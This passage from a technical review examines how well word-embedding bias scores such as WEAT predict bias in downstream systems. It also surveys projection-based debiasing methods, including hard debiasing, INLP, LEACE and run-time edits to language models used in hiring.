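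Some of the systems did coreference resolution, such as identifying "she" as the farmer in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming". A biased system is more likely to get this sentence wrong than the same sentence with "he". Other systems detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. For every system, the researchers compared precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds) between groups. Combining the tasks, WEAT tests, embedding methods and output measures gave 32 comparisons.

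If WEAT reliably predicted bias in a system's output, all 32 comparisons would show a clear positive correlation. Coreference came closest, with a moderate positive correlation for word2vec but none for fastText. English hate speech detection showed no overall correlation. For recall, this was because one method of editing the vectors gave a moderate positive correlation and the other a moderate negative one, which cancelled out. The Spanish systems showed no positive correlation for gender bias and only one for bias against migrants, in a small subset of the data.

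The direction of the output bias could depend on the embedding method. English systems with unedited fastText vectors had 10 points higher precision on hate speech against men than on hate speech against women, while those with unedited word2vec vectors had 4 points lower.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues chose not to use hard debiasing. They expected it to lower WEAT scores without changing the output, since Gonen and Goldberg had shown that it leaves the gendered clusters in place. Goldfarb-Tarrant's team instead removed stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training text, or used Attract-Repel, an algorithm that pulls chosen words together and pushes others apart. Their results show that WEAT can fail to predict bias in a system's output even after edits that move many words within the embedding, but this is only indirect evidence about hard debiasing. They also tested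 only classifiers and left text generation to future work.

### A larger gender gap after hard debiasing

Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) tested hard debiasing itself in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*. Bolukbasi was the lead author of the 2016 paper. They used 397,340 online biographies, each with one of 28 occupations and a binary gender label. A recurrent network read each biography through frozen GloVe vectors and predicted the occupation. For each occupation, such as surgeon, the gap between genders is

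| P(predicts surgeon, given a female surgeon) − P(predicts surgeon, given a male surgeon) |,

and the researchers averaged this over all 28 occupations. They also trained a second classifier to guess the person's gender from the network's final hidden representation of the biography.

| Treatment | Accuracy | Gap between genders | Gender guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GloVe | 81.8% | 9.1 points | 86% |
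| Gendered words removed from the text | 80.4% | 7.0 points | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 11.9 points | 88% |
| Every word projected, pairs merged | 81.7% | 6.9 points | 66% |
| Every word projected | 81.5% | 10.3 points | – |
| Pairs merged | 81.7% | 8.0 points | – |

Hard debiasing increased the gap by almost a third. Prost and colleagues argue that it gives the network a clearer signal of gender. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and in the original vectors their small gender components vary a great deal from one biography to the next. When the researchers averaged the gender components of all the words in each biography, the averages for men's and women's biographies overlapped heavily, with means of −0.166 and −0.138. Gendered words alone, such as "she" and "Mr.", separated the two groups well. Hard debiasing sets the neutral words' gender components to zero but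 preserves the difference between "she" and "he", which makes gender easier to detect. The network can then more easily learn associations such as most nurses in the training data being women.

This explains the direction of the change, but perhaps not its size. A recurrent network doesn't have to average all the words, so it could already pick out "she" in the original vectors. The second classifier's accuracy also rose by only two points. The paper gives one result for each treatment, so some of the increase may be chance. Still, the experiment gives no sign that hard debiasing helped, even though it would have reduced the occupation words' direct bias to zero.

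The most effective treatment, which the paper calls strong debiasing, removes the gender direction from every word and gives "she" and "he" the same vector. Removing the direction alone did not help, presumably because the two pronouns still differed in other dimensions. As with the merging penalty in dialogue models, merging the pairs accounts for most of the improvement but loses the difference between "she" and "he". That loss is acceptable in an occupation classifier but not in a system that has to talk about people.

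### Wrongly flagged authors and missed hate speech

Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined two kinds of error in *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*. They defined author bias as wrongly flagging harmless posts more often when their authors belong to a particular group, and target bias as missing more of the hate speech directed at a particular group. They applied hard and soft debiasing to word2vec, fastText and GloVe vectors, with up to three directions in the bias subspace, and trained a recurrent network on each version with the vectors frozen. They measured author bias on 83,077 tweets with known author demographics and target bias on 44,671 posts with labelled targets.

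According to the paper's text, hard debiasing lowered the rate at which the detector wrongly flagged female authors relative to male authors, but the published coefficients show a drop only with GloVe and a rise with the other two embeddings. A positive coefficient means that the detector flags women more often. The coefficient went from −0.020 to 0.128 with word2vec, from −0.075 to 0.051 with fastText, and from 0.046 to about zero with GloVe. These figures fit better with the paper's conclusion that debiasing the embedding cannot effectively reduce author bias.

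Hard debiasing also made the word2vec detector miss relatively more hate speech against women (p = 0.041). The other changes in target bias after hard debiasing were not significant. With so many combinations of embedding, method and group, one or two p-values just below 0.05 could easily occur by chance.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether three embedding scores predicted these errors. One score measured how close group words were to supposedly neutral words, another measured stereotyped analogies, and a sentiment score measured associations with positive and negative words. They conclude that the scores predict target bias but not author bias. For race, better closeness and analogy scores were associated with fewer missed attacks on Black and Asian people relative to white people. For gender, only the sentiment score was significantly associated with missed attacks on women, although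 the closeness and analogy scores are the two closest to what hard debiasing tries to fix.

In fastText, hard debiasing cut the gender analogy score from 0.532 to 0.220, but the detector missed relatively more hate speech against women. In GloVe, the score stayed almost the same, at 0.095 and 0.099, but the detector missed relatively less. Even the significant associations call for caution, because a score can take only nine values for each type of bias (three embeddings in three versions each), however many posts the analysis includes. Differences unrelated to debiasing between word2vec, fastText and GloVe could also produce these associations.

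### Embedding scores that disagree with each other

An embedding score is unlikely to predict bias in output in general if other scores for the same vectors contradict it. In *On the Generalization of Projection-Based Gender Debiasing in Word Embedding*, Fersini, Candelieri and Pastore (2023) compared four scores before and after hard and soft debiasing of word2vec, fastText and GloVe. The three embeddings mostly responded in the same way.

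Hard debiasing improved WEAT scores most clearly. It lowered the effect size for words describing male and female roles from about 1.8 to between 0.74 and 0.82 in all three embeddings. Dev and Phillips' rank correlation between closeness to male and to female terms also rose in most tests, for example from 0.363 to 0.904 for words about appearance in word2vec. A score for negative sentiment improved less, and it got slightly worse for career and family words in word2vec.

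The fourth score comes from an analogy test. Each question offers four word pairs, and the program picks the one whose difference vector is most similar to he − she. One pair is gendered by definition, one reflects a stereotype, and two are irrelevant. The table shows how often the program picked each type.

| Embedding | Definitional, before / after hard debiasing | Stereotyped, before / after | Irrelevant, before / after |
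|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 82.6% / 79.5% | 13.4% / 11.6% | 3.9% / 8.9% |
| fastText | 91.1% / 82.0% | 6.5% / 6.1% | 2.3% / 11.9% |
| GloVe | 83.5% / 80.9% | 11.5% / 7.9% | 5.0% / 11.1% |

The fall in definitional answers seems better described as a loss of useful gender information, because the program also chose stereotyped pairs less often and irrelevant pairs more often. Fersini and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign of bias. The word lists are a likely cause of the loss. A definitional pair should normally beat a pair of neutralized words, which scores zero. But if the algorithm has mistakenly neutralized the definitional words too, every pair has a similarity near zero, and the definitional pair can lose. WEAT and the rank correlation would not reveal this damage.

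*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that many bias scores for neural language models are incompatible with one another, and that results change with the sentence templates and vectors that researchers choose. It recommends also testing for bias in the final task.

### Debiased vectors as a measuring instrument

A score can also fall because the vectors used to calculate it have changed. This happened when Yeo and Chen scored GPT-2's occupations with hard-debiased vectors, and again when they did the same for XLNet, a language model from Google. With the original vectors, XLNet's occupations averaged 0.099 after female prompts and −0.005 after male ones. With the debiased vectors, the averages were 0.043 and 0.018, so the gap shrank by 76%, almost exactly as much as for GPT-2.

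The two drops are similar because only the scoring vectors had changed, not the models. Yeo and Chen offer the debiased score as a measure of how gendered a job title is by definition, and do not claim to have made the models fairer. But the score could mislead a developer who debiased a generator and scored its output with the same edited vectors. It would improve even if the generator still wrote that women work as nurses and men as surgeons. Scoring both versions of the generator with the original vectors, or counting the occupations, avoids this.

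### Mismatched and noisy tests

Weak correlations do not prove that vectors and output are unrelated, since bad measurements can hide a real relationship. If r is the true correlation between two quantities, and a and b are the reliabilities of the two measures (the share of their variance that isn't random error), the observed correlation is about

r × √(ab).

In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) trained each embedding 32 times from different random starting points to measure how much chance affects bias scores. Most words had reliabilities above 0.6, so this randomness can weaken a correlation but would not usually erase it. If both measures being compared had reliabilities of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.48. The choice of formula was a bigger problem. Three common formulas gave scores that correlated at 0.84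 to 0.92 overall, but for most individual words they agreed poorly on which gendered word pairs showed more bias.

Output measures are also noisy, especially for generated text. Sampling temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, without changing its vectors. In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022), raising GPT-2's temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the share of negative sentences from 4.6% to 15.6%.

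A more serious objection to Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' study is that their tests measured different biases. WEAT compared gender words with words for mathematics, science, careers, arts and family, while the coreference test used jobs such as physician and secretary. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) repeated the English experiments with matched word lists. For coreference, they computed WEAT with the occupations and pronouns from the test sentences. For hate speech, they selected words typical of hateful and harmless tweets and of each group. They made 45 versions of the embeddings, again without hard debiasing. The table gives the range of rank correlations between WEAT and the output measures.

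| Output measure | Standard word lists | Matched word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

This is the best evidence that an embedding score can predict output. But the matched lists also determined which words the researchers edited. With matched lists, they moved "physician" closer to or further from "she", then tested whether a system linked those same words. With the standard lists, they mostly edited words that play no part in the coreference test. The rise in correlation from about zero to 0.9 therefore reflects both a better measurement and a more relevant edit. Hate-speech detection, where a system judges a whole tweet, showed little correlation even with matched lists.

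The high correlation is also of little use to users of hard debiasing, because it comes from embeddings with a wide range of WEAT scores, whereas hard debiasing pushes the score for occupations and pronouns close to zero for every embedding. Katô and Miyao found that when the WEAT score was zero, a coreference system could still have an F-score about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences. They advise against using WEAT in place of the output test.

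Matching the embedding score to the output measure had a similarly uneven effect in Cao and colleagues' study of 19 language models. When the score used pleasant and unpleasant words, its correlation with gender differences in the toxicity of generated text was 0.21. With toxic and non-toxic words, it rose to 0.91. For race the correlation stayed at 0.41, and for gender bias in two toxicity classifiers it was still below 0.2. Using the same dataset to measure both embeddings and output can also inflate the correlation. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) recomputed a measure that had correlated strongly with output under those conditions, this time using a different dataset about gender, and the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025).

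### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of language models measure internal bias through the probabilities a model gives to words instead of through its vectors. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) calculated how much more often a model chose each of 40 occupations when a sentence contained a male pronoun than when it contained a female one. They used the same measure when the model continued the text and when it was given a multiple-choice prompt. The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or more in models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families.

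This shows that the same occupations remain stereotyped, but not that the amount of bias stays the same. In Llama 3 70B, a prompt without examples cut the average bias from 22.0% to 9.9%, although the pattern across occupations hardly changed. Both measurements also record the model's behaviour on the same sentences, so they are much more likely to agree with each other than word vectors are to agree with a finished system.

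*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, by Abdullah X (2026), measured association and behaviour with different tasks. Eight recent models estimated how likely people with certain Chilean surnames were to have attended prestigious schools and universities. They then scored candidates who were identical except for their surnames for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. Gemini 3.6 Flash's estimated probability of high status was 62 percentage points higher for upper-class surnames than for common ones, but its decisions hardly differed between them. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.20 (p = 0.633).

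With only eight models, that figure is compatible with anything from a moderate negative correlation to a strong positive one. Most of the models also showed almost no bias in their decisions, so there was little for the associations to predict. The individual cases are more informative because they show that a model can have a strong association that doesn't affect its decisions when it is given relevant evidence about the candidates.

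Changing the internal bias and then measuring the output is a more direct test than a correlation. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) did this in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. They used further training rather than projection to make three language models give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. They then trained the models to predict employment, income and credit risk. In 23 of 27 comparisons, the retrained models had smaller gender disparities than the originals.

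The output changed much less than the associations did. In Llama 3.1, the difference between the probabilities of the two answers fell by 89%, from 0.560 to 0.059. When the same model predicted incomes, a measure of the difference in error rates between men and women fell by only 7%, from 0.300 to 0.280. On the credit data, the difference in accuracy between men and women fell from 0.146 to 0.084, but the difference in how often the model gave each a favourable prediction rose from 0.050 to 0.118.

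## Projecting out group information inside language models

A language model computes a new vector for "nurse" in every sentence, so neutralizing the word's entry in the embedding table doesn't by itself determine how the model writes about nurses. Since 2020, researchers have therefore tried to remove group information from the model's hidden states. They still project out a direction, but the projection now runs every time the model processes text.

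Unlike a static embedding, a language model has a hidden state for every token at each layer, so a developer has to choose which ones to edit. The hidden state for "she" also reflects the rest of the sentence, so researchers use whole texts to define the direction instead of a short list of word pairs.

How much projection differs from editing an embedding table depends on the layer. At the last hidden state, projection is equivalent to editing every output vector, including those for "she" and "he". Hard debiasing exempts gendered words, but nobody can list the hidden states that should be exempt. Projection at an earlier layer has no equivalent edit to the output table. However, later layers can copy the direction from hidden states that were not edited, or rebuild it, as they can after an edit to the input embedding.

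A developer can easily switch a run-time edit on when a model ranks job applicants and off when it writes a story. But the edit requires access to the model's hidden states, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

### Applying the 2016 recipe to sentences

Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) adapted hard debiasing to whole sentences in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*. They collected sentences with gendered words from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit and two collections of speech, then copied each one, swapping the gendered word for its opposite. A language model turned every sentence into a vector, and principal component analysis found the main directions in which the originals and copies differed. Their method, Sent-Debias, subtracts a new sentence's projection onto those directions from its vector. Varied sentences gave better results than simple templates such as "This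 is" followed by a word.

Sent-Debias has no equalize step, because nobody can list every pair of sentences that differ only in gender. It removes a sentence vector's component in the estimated subspace, but doesn't guarantee that a neutral sentence is equally close to its male and female counterparts.

The published formula centres the male sentences on their own average and the female sentences on theirs, which would remove the average gender difference before the analysis begins. The main directions would then reflect whatever else varies among the sentences, such as topic. The paper's listing of the algorithm has a different subscript there, so the formula may contain a misprint.

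On a sentence version of WEAT, the projection reduced the effect size for the association between names and career or family words in BERT from 0.477 to −0.096. In a copy of BERT trained further to classify film reviews, the effect size went from 0.036 to −0.109, so the projection created a small reversed association where there had been almost none.

### Repeated projection with a trained classifier

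Iterative null-space projection (INLP) replaces the word pairs with a classifier. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. If w is its list of weights, they replace each vector x with

x_new = x − (x·w) w / |w|².

Now x_new·w is zero for every vector, so this classifier can no longer tell the vectors apart. A new classifier may still find gender in other coordinates, so INLP trains one on the edited vectors, removes its direction and repeats. It aims to stop when no linear classifier predicts gender better than guessing.

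The researchers first tested INLP on GloVe vectors, using 7,500 strongly female-leaning words, 7,500 strongly male-leaning ones and 7,500 neutral ones. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating the two genders had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. Removing just ten learned directions lowered it to 54.4%, whereas removing the differences between the ten word pairs from 2016 lowered it only to 80.7%. Those differences evidently left out much of the gender information that a classifier can find.

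INLP also broke up the gendered clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found after hard debiasing. But a small neural network could still identify a word's original gender leaning with 85.0% accuracy. Another non-linear classifier did no better than chance, so the result depends on the classifier. The neighbours of occupation words changed less than the clusters did. The correlation between an occupation's original leaning and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

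Repeated projection can also reduce accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers on BERT vectors of online biographies. The average gap between women and men in how often a program recognized their profession fell from 0.184 to 0.095, but overall accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

### Removing all linear information at once

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that so many rounds are unnecessary. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. If women and men have the same average vector, their average scores are the same whatever the classifier's weights. With the usual training losses, the classifier then can't do better than giving everyone the same score. The converse also holds, so an edit must make the averages equal and needs to do nothing more. For two groups, removing one direction is enough.

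Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) had found the same thing by experiment in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. A single projection along the difference between the group averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the words' neighbours less, though INLP produced better WEAT scores.

Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the vectors least. Let d be the difference between the two group averages, m the overall average and C the covariance matrix of the vectors. When C has an inverse, the general formula reduces for two groups to

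x_new = x − [ dᵀC⁻¹(x − m) / dᵀC⁻¹d ] d.

The vector moves only along d, as in an ordinary projection, but C⁻¹ changes how far it moves. Suppose the group averages differ only in the first coordinate. An ordinary projection sets that coordinate to zero. LEACE replaces it with its best linear prediction from the other coordinates, which keeps the part of it that was correlated with them. The other coordinates have the same average in both groups, so the prediction does too.

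In a comparable test on BERT's biography vectors, LEACE lowered the gap between women and men from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### What equal averages leave behind

Those biography figures come from a linear classifier trained on the original vectors and then given the edited ones. When Belrose and colleagues retrained it on the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement. Lu and colleagues' coreference program had also regained bias when training updated its debiased vectors. Here the vectors stayed fixed, and the retrained classifier used them differently.

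This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the gap is between women and men in the same profession, while LEACE equalizes the averages of all women and all men. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, x, which is 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, and y, which is 1 for women and −1 for men. Half of the people are women, 80% of the women are nurses and 80% of the men are surgeons. The average woman is (0.6, 1) and the average man is (−0.6, −1). Any linear edit that makes these averages equal, including LEACE, can keep only one number per person, proportional to 5x − 3y.

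| Person | Share of that gender | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 80% | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Female surgeon | 20% | (−1, 1) | −8 |
| Male nurse | 20% | (1, −1) | 8 |
| Male surgeon | 80% | (−1, −1) | −2 |

The average is now zero for both genders, so a standard linear classifier learns nothing about gender. But among the nurses, every woman has a 2 and every man an 8. A non-linear classifier can identify gender without being given the profession, because the four values are all different. Guessing "woman" for every positive number would also be right 80% of the time, since the positive numbers belong to nurses. The theorem allows this because it covers the losses used in training, not the share of correct guesses.

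*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that a linear edit cannot avoid this conflict. In the example, suppose an edit also made women and men equal on average within each profession, with an average of a for nurses and b for surgeons. The overall average would be 0.8a + 0.2b for women and 0.2a + 0.8b for men. These are equal only if a = b, which makes nurses and surgeons equal on average too. Whenever gender and profession are associated, a linear edit has to leave gender readable within professions, leave it readable overall, or remove the linear information about profession.

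Their experiments used images, but the proof applies equally to text. After LEACE, attributes of faces could still be detected within groups in all four image models they tested. In chest X-rays, a classifier could still detect whether a patient had a chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis, although a test over all patients suggested that little had leaked. He and colleagues propose equalizing the averages within each diagnosis, which keeps more of the useful signal but also keeps whatever the diagnosis reveals about the tube.

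Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed the problem in 2020. In their biography experiment, they trained each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. That works for sorting people into 28 professions, but an open conversation has no fixed set of groups within which to equalize the averages.

Later layers can also restore the attribute, because they can turn a difference that only a non-linear classifier detects into a linear one. Belrose and colleagues therefore edit every layer in order. They fit LEACE to the first layer and apply it, compute the next layer from the edited states, and fit LEACE again. Fitting LEACE to every layer of the unedited model would work less well, because each edit changes the states in later layers.

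The test of LEACE removed information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, not gender. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing equally many random directions left it at 0.69. The model evidently relied on the information that LEACE removed. Removing gender should raise the error less, because grammar matters for almost every word.

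Belrose and colleagues doubt that any practical edit could block every non-linear classifier without destroying useful information. *Shielded Representations* (2023) attempts a partial solution by using a neural network classifier to find the directions to project out. Such a classifier responds to different coordinates for different inputs, so each vector gets its own direction.

### Projection while GPT-2 writes

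Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, applied INLP to GPT-2 as it generated text. They trained classifiers to predict gender or religion from the hidden state for an unfinished sentence, and projected out the directions found. Because full projection damaged the text, they mixed the two sets of word probabilities:

P(next word) = α P_edited + (1 − α) P_original.

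In one version, the program recalculates α at each word. It takes the likely next words that have a large gender projection in GloVe and averages their projections, weighting each by the word's probability. If two such words have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and projections of 0.6 and 0.2, α is (0.18 + 0.02) / 0.4 = 0.5. This makes the edit stronger where a stereotyped word is likely to come next. No single change to the output table could reproduce this, because α depends on the context.

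A classifier rated how favourably a text portrays a person. For prompts about how much respect someone received, the gap between men and women in negative portrayals fell from 0.160 to 0.003. For prompts about occupations, it fell from 0.084 to 0.034, though the gap in positive portrayals rose from 0.004 to 0.012.

Human raters noticed less of a change in texts about religious groups. On a scale of 1 to 5, average fairness rose from 3.93 to 4.00, and clarity fell from 4.97 to 4.93. The gap in fairness between texts about different groups narrowed from 0.74 to 0.59, a clearer improvement, though most of the gap remained.

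Liang, Wu and colleagues also tried replacing INLP's learned directions with a bias subspace like that of the 2016 method. They report that it improved fairness with little effect on how well GPT-2 predicted text. This is the closest test of the neutralize step in a GPT-2 generator, but it edits hidden states and has no equalize step. All versions worked less well on sentences from real sources than on templates. The classifier behind the INLP version was right 88% of the time on templates but only about 63% on real sentences, so its directions were probably less reliable there.

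*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compared five methods on the smallest GPT-2. Besides Sent-Debias, INLP and CDA, it tested dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during extra training, and Self-Debias, which gives the model a prompt that encourages discriminatory text and then lowers the probability of the words this prompt makes likely. The two main tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, measure how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to an alternative, so 50% means no preference. The table shows the results for gender.

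| Method | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.65% | 56.87% | 30.2 |
| Sent-Debias | 56.05% | 56.11% | 65.5 |
| INLP | 60.17% | 53.44% | 42.5 |
| CDA | 64.02% | 56.87% | 35.3 |
| Dropout | 63.35% | 57.63% | 37.4 |
| Self-Debias | 60.84% | 56.11% | 31.9 |

Sent-Debias had the best StereoSet score but more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity. Lu and colleagues did worse damage by editing a trained LSTM's embedding, and in both cases the bias score may have improved because the model got worse. As Meade and colleagues point out, a model that chose at random would get a perfect StereoSet score of 50%. The edited GPT-2 was far from random, since it still preferred a meaningful sentence to an unrelated one 87% of the time, compared with 91% before the edit. Some of its improvement may therefore be real, but the scores can't show how much.

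The projections were less reliable for other groups. INLP left GPT-2's StereoSet scores for race and religion almost unchanged. Sent-Debias moved the CrowS-Pairs score for religion from 62.86% to 35.24%, which is on the other side of 50% and further from it, though CrowS-Pairs has only 105 sentence pairs about religion. Meade and colleagues also limited INLP to ten classifiers for GPT-2, compared with 80 for the other models, because using more made it unstable. None of these tests measures bias in text that the models generated.

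Wang, Cheng and Henao (2023), in *Toward Fairness in Text Generation via Mutual Information Minimization*, object that projection assumes bias is linear. They add a small trainable layer to GPT-2 just before it scores the next word, where a projection could also go. They train the layer to make the hidden states less informative about which gender a sentence mentions, with a second objective to preserve the model's ability to predict text. They report better fairness and language modelling than the methods they compared it with. Training a layer takes more work than computing a direction, but it allows non-linear edits.

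### Editing models that screen job applicants

The most encouraging results for run-time editing concern hiring decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real information technology résumés, changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked whether to interview the candidate. All the prompts told the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, four open models' interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than two percentage points.

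The instructions stopped working when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and culture. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. In every biased case, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. When models explained their decisions, they never mentioned race or gender.

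Karvonen and Marks then edited the hidden states of the four open models. They took synthetic descriptions of decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, in versions about people of different races and genders. For each layer they averaged the hidden states over all tokens, separately for each group. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length one to get a direction u. With b as the midpoint between the two groups' average projections on u, the edit for one attribute is

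v_new = v − (v·u − b) u.

The program applies this for race and gender at every token in every layer.

Hard debiasing sets a neutral word's projection to zero. The main change here is to set the hidden state's projection to the midpoint b instead. Suppose the average projection is 12 for one group and 10 for the other. Setting both to zero would remove the difference of 2, but also a large component that the groups share and that later layers may depend on. Setting both to 11 removes the difference and moves a typical hidden state by only 1. In early tests, setting the projection to zero worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

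After the edit, the gaps were usually below one percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only racial cue in a résumé was membership of a college's alumni network. Without the edit, models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges such as Howard over those linked to colleges such as Georgetown. This is better evidence than the results for names, because the directions came from different cues in a different kind of text. Colleges also differ in prestige, so the original preference may not have been entirely about race.

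Karvonen and Marks report that Nguyen and Tan (2025) had earlier removed a race subspace from two smaller models, which cut bias by about half but generalized poorly to differently worded prompts. Word embeddings had a similar problem, since a direction worked best on the word pairs used to define it. Karvonen and Marks found directions that transferred much better, perhaps because they averaged over many scenarios and all token positions, but they did not test which choice made the difference.

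A linear classifier can still detect race or gender after their edit. To prevent this, LEACE's theorem requires the group averages to be equal in every coordinate. Dividing by the standard deviations makes u point in a different direction from the difference between the averages, so subtracting along u leaves some of that difference in place. If the averages differ by (2, 2) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, u points along (2, 1), and a difference of (−0.4, 0.8) remains. The method therefore doesn't guarantee that the vectors are free of group information, and the evidence for it is the change in decisions.

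To check for side effects, Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

Projecting out group information impaired two models negligibly but the smallest one noticeably. In settings where the models had not been biased, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8 percentage points.

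This kind of edit suits hiring because a fair hiring decision shouldn't depend on race or gender. Replies in conversation often depend on gender, and an exam like MMLU would probably not reveal whether an edited model had started to confuse pronouns. Karvonen and Marks aimed only to make decisions fairer, and they accept that a model may still contain stereotypes, for instance about nurses.

Most of these methods need examples labelled by group, which a developer may not have. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) uses the text of people's profiles instead, and tests this on question-and-answer forums with language models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The benefit varies with the data. In one set of results for Stack Overflow, the gap between groups fell from 4.5 to 1.5 points, while the score on the main task fell from 69.7 to 68.0. On a forum about English, the gap fell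 only from 10.2 to 7.7. On a third forum, a simpler erasure method widened the gap from 6.0 to 7.3.

### Steering and open-ended text

Steering adds a vector to the hidden states instead of removing a component. Adding the same vector v to every state doesn't change the difference between any two states, because (h₁ + v) − (h₂ + v) = h₁ − h₂, so group information is just as readable at that layer as before. Steering can change a model's behaviour only because later layers respond differently to the shifted states.

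*Shifting Perspectives* (2025) compared steering vectors with several other ways of reducing bias. On BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes, steering gave the best results for eight of nine social characteristics. Further training did better than steering on StereoSet, and the vector for religion did poorly on both tests. Steering lowered the model's MMLU accuracy, originally 50.7%, by 3.9%, less than the other methods did. In both BBQ and StereoSet, the model chooses among given answers, so the results don't show how it would phrase its own replies.

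*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) comes closer to open-ended text. It changes the gender encoded in Llama-2-7B's hidden states, then measures the effect on the next word and whether the original gender can still be detected. Before the edit, a newly trained classifier correctly identified gender from 78.1% of the states. Adding a steering vector made words of the requested gender more probable than words of the original gender in 92.6% of cases, but a new classifier then identified the original gender from 99.3% of the states.

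A likely reason is that the edit pushes female states one way and male states the other, so the direction of the push indicates which side each state started on. Karvonen and Marks' edit avoids this by moving every state to the same midpoint.

The paper's own method separates a state into gender and everything else, then rebuilds it with the requested gender. It made words of that gender more probable in 99.2% of cases and lowered recovery of the original gender to 63.3%. It also lowered the accuracy of recovering the person's profession by 6.7 points, from 56.2%.

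When the model generated longer text, rebuilding the hidden state at every step introduced small errors that accumulated. These errors, which a test of one word would miss, raised perplexity substantially and made the text preserve the profession less well. A gentler version, which presumably adds a correction to the original state instead of replacing it, kept perplexity close to that of the unedited model. At full strength, it removed all the words that had indicated the original gender and lost almost no information about the profession.

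This gives strong control over which gender the text mentions, but a reply about a user's sister should keep "she" without assuming that the sister is a nurse. Removing every sign of the original gender would make such a reply wrong, and the model might still choose a stereotyped job for whichever gender it mentions instead.
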